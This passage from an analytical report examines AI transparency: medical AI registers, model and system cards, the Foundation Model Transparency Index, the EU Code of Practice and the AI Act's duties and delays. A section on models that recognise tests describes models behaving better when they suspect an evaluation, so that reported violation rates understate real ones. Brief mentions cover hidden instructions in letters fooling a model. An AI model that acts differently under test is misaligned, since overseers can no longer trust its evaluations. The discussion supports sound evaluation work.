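Without information about the training data, a hospital also cannot tell whether the patients in it resembled its own. Suppose a hospital with many Asian patients compares Transpara with a product whose maker has published nothing about its training data. Only Transpara comes with a warning, so the other product may look safer even if it has the same weakness. Voluntary disclosure can therefore put companies that disclose weaknesses at a disadvantage. The hospital could resolve the question by externally validating both products on its own scans.

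Patients can check much less. Participants in the German focus groups described in *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* did not feel able to judge the quality of diagnostic AI. They wanted to know what types of data the developers had used and how accurate the algorithm was, but were unsure whether this would make them trust a diagnosis of their own. They considered the developer's reputation a good indicator of quality, but a good reputation does not guarantee it, as Epic's first sepsis model showed. A patient also has to find out which product analysed her scan before she can look it up.

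### Registers and labels since 2025

In January 2023 only four of the 14 products were in EUDAMED, and their entries did not explain how the companies had developed or tested them. Manufacturers have had to register their devices since 28 May 2026, according to *EUDAMED*, a page by the Austrian medical device regulator BASG. Devices already on the market had until late November, according to DQS's *EUDAMED is operational*. A hospital should now therefore be able to look up every CE-marked imaging product still on sale.

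The public cannot find out how well a product works from EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database. Its parts for clinical studies and safety incidents are still under development. Ong and colleagues reviewed 20 medical device databases in May 2025 and found no clinical validation results in EUDAMED. The EU's naming system for devices also has no terms for AI, so users cannot simply ask for a list of AI products.

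Other organisations provide some of the missing information. The Health AI Register, run by van Leeuwen's employer Romion Health, includes published evidence where it exists. The Royal College of Radiologists' register shows where British hospitals use each product.

Product labels could inform the public about training data. *Guiding AI in radiology*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, suggests optional "model cards" that list the age, gender, ethnicity and other illnesses of the patients in the training data. The AI Act requires instructions for use, but these are meant for deployers such as hospitals, so patients may never see them.

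Labels also have to be easy to use. *Transparency in healthcare AI* (Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers saw a simplified version of the headings for these instructions. Each participant got two questions, such as which types of patient were underrepresented in testing, and chose the section most likely to contain the answer. The results suggest that users would have trouble finding some of the information.

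Ong and colleagues propose a minimum set of public information for every approved device, with a note wherever the manufacturer has withheld something. The note need not reveal trade secrets, and it would let a hospital tell whether a test's results are confidential or nobody has done the test.

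## How developers of general-purpose models document them

The maker of a breast-screening product can test it for that one use and publish the result. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can end up in a hospital, a bank or a children's game, and its developer may not know which. The AI Act calls the companies that build products on such models "downstream providers". They usually cannot inspect the training data, so they depend on the developer's documents for much of what they have to tell their own customers.

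If the loan firm uses a hosted model to summarise applicants' letters, it needs to know how often the model leaves out a debt, whether the model can handle letters in Polish, and whether an applicant could manipulate it by hiding an instruction in a letter.

### Model cards, system cards and data documentation

A model card is a short standard description of a model, inspired partly by nutrition labels. Hugging Face, a leading website for sharing AI models, recommends sections on training, evaluation, uses and limitations, among others.

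A system card is a long safety report that a company publishes with a major model. It describes how the company tested for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, for instance, explains how staff and automated filters look for abuse and when the company warns, suspends or bans a user.

Data documentation records where the training data came from, how much there was, and how the developer selected and cleaned it. It can be a separate document or part of a model card.

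| Document | Element of transparency it could meet | What the loan firm might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Communication of abilities and limits | The maximum length of a letter |
| System card | Communication of risks | How often hidden instructions fooled the model in tests |
| Data documentation | Traceability | Whether the training data included much Polish |

None of these documents explains why a model produced a particular summary, so they can offer only the substitutes for explanation that the expert group accepts for "black boxes".

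### What thirteen companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) Of these indicators, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and risks; and 36 concern its use. A developer earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough detail.

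This is the third and latest edition, from December 2025. It covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so it is a better guide to the companies' habits than to the models they sell now. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then submit corrections, after which scores rose by almost ten points on average.

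The mean score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and without it the mean would have been 36. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) came second and third. The best-known developers scored lower: Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

| Area | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Size and content of the training data | 15% |
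| Amount and type of use | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Who uses the model and with what benefit | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

Companies disclose the most about safeguards for products built on their models, followed by acceptable-use rules, and the least about their training data. OpenAI earned 80% of the points for safeguards built into the model and 60% for risks, but none for the content of its training data, its computing power or the basic properties of the model. A company can therefore publish detailed system cards without making its models much more traceable.

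Published test results are also hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies reported how capable their models were, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let others repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Such overlap is a form of data leakage, and outsiders can rarely measure it without access to that data.

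Companies earn points for disclosing a fact, whether or not it reflects well on them, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe or accurate. A company can even earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it.

#### Whether companies have become more secretive

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The fall exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers made the test harder and added four companies, all of which scored below the average. They wrote 55 new indicators and kept only nine unchanged. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation".

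The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This lowers scores, since a company that writes its own report can include facts it has never published. Companies whose reports the researchers wrote scored about half as much as the others, though they may also have been more secretive to begin with.

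Some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. Seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, and in several cases a company stopped disclosing information it had given before. In 2024 AI21 Labs stated that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. A year later neither company disclosed these details. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI's system card for o3 contained far less about how the company enforces its rules than the one for GPT-4.

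### Ordinary developers' model cards

Most people who publish models have no legal department or safety team. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined what they write by analysing every model card on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study used keyword searches to identify the sections in each card.

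| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out how well it worked. Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only 26.9% of evaluation sections. About 4% of all model cards therefore gave such figures in an evaluation section, although some developers may have put them elsewhere. The figures also tended to be averages over a whole test set, which can hide poor results for particular groups, as in the Copenhagen emergency-call system.

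The limitations sections were often of little use. Fewer than a third covered weaknesses in the data, and a similar share covered weaknesses in the model. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of these sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was "not intended for production". Disclaimers may protect the developer, but users learn more from a description of when the model fails.

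Automation may be the easiest way to get developers to document more. Model-building software generated 85% of the environmental sections from a standard template. A tool could presumably add test results in the same way, although a person would still have to think about the model's limitations.

A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had short ones or none, and needed about 40 minutes for each. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with those of similar models, so developers who want users have a reason to write a card. But the 40 minutes covered only writing up existing information, and a developer who has never tested a model on different groups of people would need much longer.

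These data are old, and many of the models were small experiments not intended for sale. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 more recent cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them, but out-of-scope uses in only about 60% and interpretability in about 20%. Cards may have improved, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the newer sample was small and used different categories, and nobody seems to have repeated the full count.

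### The Code of Practice

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it make three promises under its transparency chapter.

1. It writes documentation for each model, keeps it up to date, and stores old versions until ten years after the model's release.
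2. It gives the relevant parts to downstream providers and, on request, to the authorities.
3. It checks the quality of these records and protects them from unintended changes.

The chapter includes a form that specifies who receives each item. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most products built on them.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
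|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the company obtained and selected its data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Methods for detecting bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
| Computing power used for training | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | No |

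The authorities may ask only for what they strictly need, and must keep it confidential. Companies need not publish the form, though the Code encourages them to consider publishing some of it. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the content used for training. This is a narrower idea of transparency than the expert group's, which also covers end-users.

The form has no field for error rates or known weaknesses. Downstream providers can ask for further information they need to understand a model's abilities and limits, and developers normally have 14 days to answer. The loan firm could therefore ask how often the model omits a debt from a summary. The developer has probably never measured this, so the firm would still have to test the model on its own letters. A separate chapter on safety and security sets further documentation duties for the most advanced models.

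The transparency chapter exempts many free and open-source models unless they pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. So it will probably do little to improve ordinary model cards on Hugging Face.

#### Who signed

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, so they must show in some other way that they comply with the same law.

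The Code's signatories in the Transparency Index, counting xAI, scored 11 points more on average than the other companies. Without IBM, the gap shrinks to four points. Wan and colleagues believe that the Code came too late to affect the 2025 scores. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, was also vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's transparency chapter.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

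For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not punish a company that broke these rules. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September a Commission spokesman, quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases".

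The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for downstream providers to report developers that break the rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This may be the most useful change for the loan firm, because it previously had little recourse if a supplier ignored its questions.

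These powers have limits. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Under the timetable in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were already on the market in August 2025. The authorities must also keep the information they receive confidential, so developers may give the AI Office better answers without giving users better documents.

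### Models that recognise tests

The test results in a system card are useful only if the model behaves the same way with real users. This may not hold for OpenAI's newer models, which can often detect when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

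The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it found that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

A model's ability to recognise tests makes the results misleading if the model suspects a test more often during testing than in ordinary use and also behaves better when it does. If the suspicion does not change its behaviour, or arises just as often in ordinary use, the test is still a fair sample of how the model behaves.

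In an invented example, a model breaks a rule in 0.5% of the tasks it identifies as likely tests and in 4% of the others. It identifies 90% of test tasks as likely tests, but only 10% of real ones.

| | Tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks in which the model suspects a test | 90% | 10% |
| Share of tasks in which it breaks a rule | 0.85% | 3.65% |

The developer could truthfully report a violation rate of 0.85% while customers saw a rate more than four times as high. More tests of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. Here the test itself affects the model's behaviour, unlike in ordinary validation problems such as Epic's sepsis model performing worse at a new hospital.

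Developers can make tests more realistic, since unrealistic data or odd responses from a simulated tool can reveal that a task is a test. They can also look for misbehaviour outside tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and while its staff use them, and has automated agents that search for misbehaviour. A system card would be more informative if it gave separate results for tasks that the model appeared to treat as tests and tasks that it did not, and reported how often the model appeared to treat real use as a test. Even this could miss a model that treats a task as a test without any visible sign.

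Downstream providers have an advantage here because they can test a model during its normal work. The loan firm can mix in 50 letters with known debts, in the same format and at the same times of day as the others, and check the summaries against those debts. The model would have little basis for distinguishing the test letters from the rest.

### Why companies withhold information, and the replies

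Companies most often cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary. Google argued that exact figures for computing power "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", especially when combined with details of the model's architecture and training data.

IBM is a counterexample, because it earned all 34 points for data, computing power and other resources and still sells its models. It also disclosed that one of them cost about $10 million. But that model is small, and IBM may have less to lose than a company whose business depends on having the most capable model. I find Google's argument reasonable for exact figures but unconvincing for rough ones. The Code's form already gives national authorities the computing power to the nearest power of ten, and a company could publish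 the same number without revealing much to a competitor.

Companies also cite security as a reason to withhold information. Google warned that attackers who know the sources of its training data could poison them, and that details of a model could help people reverse-engineer it. The risk of poisoning is a good reason not to publish a list of websites, but it does not apply to the total amount of data or the share in each language. Some security information is evidently safe to publish, since eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, describe how they protect their models from theft.

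Legal risk probably influences what companies disclose more than they admit. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for using their work without permission, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues think these lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may fear further claims if they publish the risks they have found. This explains the silence well, but it is a poor reason to withhold the information, because people whose work a company used have a legitimate interest in finding out.

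If only one company discloses its training data, it takes on a legal risk that its competitors avoid. A maker of medical software faces a similar problem when it is the only one to admit a weakness. A rule that binds every company removes most of this disadvantage, and the AI Act's requirement to publish a summary of training content is such a rule. Wan and colleagues designed their data indicators to match this requirement, so the next edition of the Index should show whether the requirement works.

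Finally, some developers declined to take part in the Index. One said that it was not an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The results contradict the third reason, because the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. The four companies of this kind in the Index averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30.

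Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. This fits with the Finnish executives telling researchers that they implemented only what the law or their customers demanded. A bank that spends millions on a model can make test results a condition of the contract, whereas someone with a monthly chatbot subscription gets only what the company publishes.

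## The AI Act: which requirements became law, and when they bind

The AI Act turns many of the guidelines' recommendations into legal duties, but most of these duties do not apply until December 2027 or later. The maker of a high-risk system will have to test it, keep records and tell customers where it fails, even if those customers lack the bargaining power to demand this themselves.

### From guidelines to law

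In April 2019 Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the expert group, described the new guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as "ethics washing". He meant that industry encourages debates about ethics to delay effective regulation. Metzinger had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, industry members objected, and the published text used only the term "critical concerns". He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world.

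A better defence of the guidelines is that the law did follow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes the guidelines as the backbone of its approach to trustworthiness. One of the red lines, social scoring, also returned as one of the nine prohibited practices listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Autonomous weapons are not on that list because the Act does not cover military uses. The lack of a dissenting opinion from any member is a weak defence, because the need for consensus probably made the text vaguer.

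Metzinger's point about time has held up better. The rules for loan-scoring software will start to apply more than eight years after the guidelines came out. Ethical debate is only one possible cause of the wait, and lawmakers blame late technical standards for the most recent delay.

The Council and the European Parliament changed the Commission's proposal considerably, for example by adding a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Recital 27 lists the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" that people should apply "when possible" in designing and using AI models. A recital explains a law's purpose but imposes no duties of its own. Recital 27 describes robustness as coping with problems and resisting attempts at misuse, and leaves out accuracy and reproducibility, which the expert group had included.

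The binding rules are in the articles, and the strictest apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, and the listed uses include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets credit. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, lift or toy. For everything else, such as software that recommends films, most of the guidelines' content remains voluntary.

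### What the Act kept, narrowed and dropped

| Element of the guidelines | Place in the AI Act | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and testing | Article 9 | Narrowed to high-risk systems |
| Records of data and methods | Article 11 (technical documentation) | Narrowed to high-risk systems |
| Records of what the system does in use | Article 12 (automatic logs) | Narrowed to high-risk systems |
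| Information on abilities, accuracy and limits | Article 13 (instructions for use) | Narrowed to high-risk systems, and addressed to deployers |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | Narrowed to high-risk systems |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Article 15 | Narrowed to high-risk systems |
| Fallback plan | Article 15 | Optional |
| Reproducibility | None | Dropped as a separate requirement |
| Telling people they face an AI | Article 50 | Kept for any AI that deals directly with people, unless this is obvious |
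| Option of a human instead | None | Dropped |

General-purpose models have their own documentation duties, which companies can meet by following the Code of Practice.

Article 14 stays close to the guidelines. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. But the provider does not have to show that overseers catch errors, although experiments have found that overseers often miss them. Articles 9 to 15 require oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but they omit the expert group's rule that less oversight calls for more testing.

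The Act is more definite about testing than the guidelines are. Article 9 requires the provider to set measures and thresholds in advance and test the system against them before sale. The loan firm could no longer wait until it had seen its results to decide what was good enough. It could still set a low threshold, because the Act does not specify one.

Article 10, on data, comes closer to requiring external validation than the guidelines did. The training and test data must reflect the place and setting in which customers will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A provider that had tested its model only on patients from three distant hospitals would have trouble meeting this requirement. However, the article does not explicitly require a test at a new site.

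The Act has no separate article on reproducibility. A system must perform consistently, and its technical file must contain dated and signed test reports so that an inspector can learn what the provider found, but nobody has to be able to repeat the experiment. The loan firm could lose its model's training code and still satisfy Article 15, as long as the finished model kept working. The 2026 amendment to the Act does use the word "reproducible", but in a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

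The requirement for a fallback plan is also weaker in the Act. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as something a robust system "may" include, so the Act does not clearly oblige companies to have one.

#### What people affected by a system will learn

Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as a bank's chatbot. The AI Act does not give those people a right to speak to a person instead. Data protection law gives them that right only for serious decisions that a machine makes alone.

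Article 26 will require the bank to tell loan applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide their applications. Article 50 does not help them because they never use the scoring software themselves. Article 26 would also cover callers to the emergency service in Copenhagen.

Article 86 of the Act lets an applicant ask the bank to explain what part the software played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This closes a loophole in the assessment list, under which a firm could claim to have explained its system after briefing only the bank's officers. The right covers only listed high-risk uses and decisions with serious effects.

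The duty to assess fundamental rights has moved from developers to deployers. Article 27 requires certain deployers, including banks that score borrowers, to make the assessment before they first use a system. Banks know their applicants better than a software firm does, but by the time they make the assessment, the firm has already built the product, and changing it is expensive.

### Eighty-seven separate duties

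Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, tried to count the duties in Articles 9 to 15. They split the text at every numbered point and at every "shall", "must" or "may", which gave 111 candidates. They removed permissions, duties that fall on the Commission or on certifiers, and sentences that only introduce a list, which left 87 duties. Four raters sorted these by whether each mainly targets a risk specific to AI, prescribes a process or requires a document.

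| Article | Duties | AI-specific risk | Process | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10: data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11: technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12: record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13: instructions for use | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14: human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15: accuracy, robustness, security | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **87** | **27** | **40** | **20** |

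Accuracy, robustness and security together account for eight duties, half as many as the instructions for use. The number of duties is a poor measure of the work involved. A developer could give the provider's contact details in a minute and spend a year making the system robust, but each counts as one duty.

The figure of 27 also understates how much of the law concerns AI risks. Article 9 scores zero because it prescribes a process, but that process requires the provider to look for every foreseeable risk, including those not named in the law. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore present their list of 40 AI-specific risk sources as a minimum. The list includes automation bias, data poisoning and unrepresentative data, but not distribution shift (another name for drift), which the loan firm would have to add itself.

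All four raters had backgrounds in AI and worked for the same institution. They agreed least about which duties target AI-specific risks, with a kappa of 0.61, and a lawyer might have classified some duties differently. The count also predates the 2026 amendment, which moved the conditions for using sensitive data to detect bias out of Article 10. Article 10 therefore now contains fewer duties than the table shows.

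### When the rules apply

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same timetable.

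| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by older systems; the ninth prohibition, on sexual images made without consent and on child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses |
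| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The disclosure duties have therefore applied since August 2026. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious, and some law enforcement systems are exempt. Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that other software can recognise it as AI-generated. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December that year to do this.

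The December 2027 date applies to the loan software. The later date will generally apply to the breast-screening products described earlier, because medical devices are regulated products. For machines, the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, and Articles 9 to 15 will not apply directly.

#### Systems already on the market

A high-risk system that is on the market before its deadline falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment clarifies that this exemption covers all copies of the same type and model. If the loan firm sells its software to one bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other banks for years without meeting Articles 9 to 15, while a competitor that launches a month later has to meet them all.

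Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. The Copenhagen emergency service has used its tool since 2020, so it probably has until then to comply if the tool's design stays the same.

For private companies, much depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act treats this as roughly the same as a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Ferrario discusses a hospital triage system whose provider retrains it overnight during a disease outbreak and adds new fairness constraints. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many of the clinicians consider it a different one that needs a full reassessment. A loan model that a firm retrains every spring raises the same question. The firm would usually be the first to judge, and it would save a great deal of work by concluding that nothing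 significant had changed.

The exemption may also discourage improvements. A firm that finds a better way to detect errors might leave it out, because redesigning the software would make the whole law apply to that product.

### Why engineers are waiting for standards

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify how to measure accuracy or how much is enough for a system that handles loans, chest X-rays or exams. In EU product law, lawmakers commonly set the goal and leave the technical detail to standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations.

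According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard has legal effect once the Commission has checked it against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the part of the law it covers. Without such a standard, the loan firm must make its own case that 70% accuracy is appropriate, and an inspector may disagree.

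Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside audit if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has applied harmonised standards or official specifications that cover all of Articles 8 to 15. Until these exist, it has to pay for an audit, which gives it a financial reason to wait for them.

The harmonised standards are well behind schedule. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later extended to August 2025. They missed both dates. By October 2026 only one standard was available, according to European Parliament Research.

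| Subject | State of the standard |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft sent to national members for comment in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Draft sent to national members for comment in May 2026 |
| The remaining subjects | In development |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the date for the finished standard. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is one of the two drafts, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* tracks the other.

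The first standard, EN 18286, supports Article 17, which covers how a provider organises its work, including its procedures and documentation. A company can now show that it has a proper procedure for testing accuracy, but it still has no harmonised standard for how to test. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's reach when it says "This standard changes everything", because none of the articles on oversight, robustness or transparency has a standard in legal effect.

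iTeh Standards lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard. The quality management standard needed about three months from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would take effect in mid-April, less than eight months before the rules for listed uses apply. A large company might manage that, but a firm with six developers would have to redesign, retest and document its product in the same period in which it learned what the standard required.

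To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip its final vote if national members approved it at the comment stage. In that case, the drafters deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Engineers may therefore build to a first edition with faults that members have already pointed out, then have to adapt to a second.

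Outsiders have also found the drafting hard to follow. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Waiting for the standards is understandable for accuracy thresholds, but much less so for the other requirements. The standards are voluntary, and a company can already work through the 66 checks that researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden derived from the guidelines and the Act. The loan firm can log its decisions and list its known errors today. A later standard might change the format of these records but would hardly make them useless.

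### Turning the Act into specifications

Even a finished standard will not be a specification for a particular product. Someone has to translate each duty into requirements that a developer can build and a tester can check, and then keep evidence that the product meets them. For the loan software, one part of Article 14 might develop like this:

| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Duty in the Act | The overseer can disregard or reverse the output |
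| General requirement | An officer can change any recommendation before the bank answers the applicant |
| Testable requirement | After a change, the decision letter follows the officer's choice, and the log stores her name, the time and her reason |
| Evidence | A test report on 50 changed decisions, with the software version |

If the law or the software changes, the firm has to find every row the change affects. With 87 duties and several requirements for each, this soon becomes too much for one person to remember.

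Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Obligation to Specification* how far organisations have got with this work. They interviewed ten experts, five from industry and five from universities, most of them in Germany. They then collected 15 responses to an online questionnaire in early 2026. The respondents included requirements engineers, project managers, business analysts and machine-learning engineers.

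Fourteen of the 15 thought the Act was at least fairly important for their work. Only one reported that their organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. Six relied on checklists, tables or wikis reviewed by hand, and none collected evidence automatically. Seven spent less than ten hours a month translating and checking legal duties, including those under data protection law.

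At the time of the questionnaire, the high-risk rules were still due to apply in August, less than five months later. The five respondents who worked in high-risk settings scored 40 out of 100 on an index of readiness, compared with 60 for the others. With so few people in the group, one or two different answers could have removed the gap. They may also have judged themselves more strictly because they knew more about what the law required.

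The respondents described several obstacles besides the missing standards. One said the main difficulty was finding the capacity to work on the Act under daily delivery pressure. Others could not get realistic customer data for testing, because customers had not consented or contracts did not allow it. A standard would not solve either problem. It should help with another difficulty, which was that respondents were unsure how to interpret the Act in a particular project.

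Eleven of the 15 planned to adopt AI tools for requirements engineering within a year, and six would let an AI agent match legal duties to project requirements. Eight preferred a tool that writes drafts and a person who approves every result. That approval is a safeguard only if reviewers notice mistakes in long lists of plausible text. In a similar task, users of coding agents approved most of the dangerous commands.

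Lai and colleagues want to build a tool of this kind, so they had some interest in finding a need for it. Their sample was small. They recruited participants through their own networks and public invitations, which probably attracted people who already cared about the Act, so the average company may be even less prepared.

### Whether the delay was justified

The European Union says it postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the standards, national authorities and certification arrangements were late. It argues that compliance would have cost companies more than lawmakers had expected, and that different countries might have interpreted the same duty differently. The questionnaire supports part of this argument. If only one of 15 organisations with an interest in the Act was ready in March, many others would have been in breach by August.

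Some critics object to the law itself, including the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who finds it excessive. A delay only partly answers that objection, because the same 87 duties will apply 16 months later. The amendment does reduce some of the burden. Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, can provide their technical documentation in a simplified form that notified bodies must accept. The loan firm would still have to carry out the tests that the form covers.

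Trade unionists fear that the changes weaken protection. Their concern is understandable, because the list of high-risk uses includes software that sorts job applications or manages workers. An applicant wrongly rejected by such a system in 2027 will not benefit from the new duties, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. If the employer bought the system before December, the exemption for existing designs may mean that later applicants do not benefit either.

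The amendment also softened the Act's requirement that companies ensure employees who work with AI know enough about it. Companies must now "take measures to support" this knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This matters for human oversight because an overseer who does not know where a system fails is unlikely to notice when it does. From December 2027, deployers of high-risk systems will have to choose overseers with suitable competence and training, but until then only the softer rule is in force.

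Other parts of the amendment strengthened protection. When a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally tell the company about the system's known limitations and failure modes and give it the technical access it needs for testing. Authorities will be able to fine original providers that refuse. This could help the loan firm get answers from the supplier of a system it adapts. However, the supplier can avoid the duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and suppliers might include that statement in every contract as a precaution.

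The case for delay is strongest for Article 15, because companies did not know what level of accuracy or security an authority would accept. It is weaker for Articles 12 and 13, on logs and instructions for use, which a provider can follow without a standard. Lawmakers could have let these two articles apply in August 2026 and postponed the others. Providers would then have had to choose their own accuracy measures for the first instructions, so a bank choosing between two products would have had figures for both but might not have been able to compare them.
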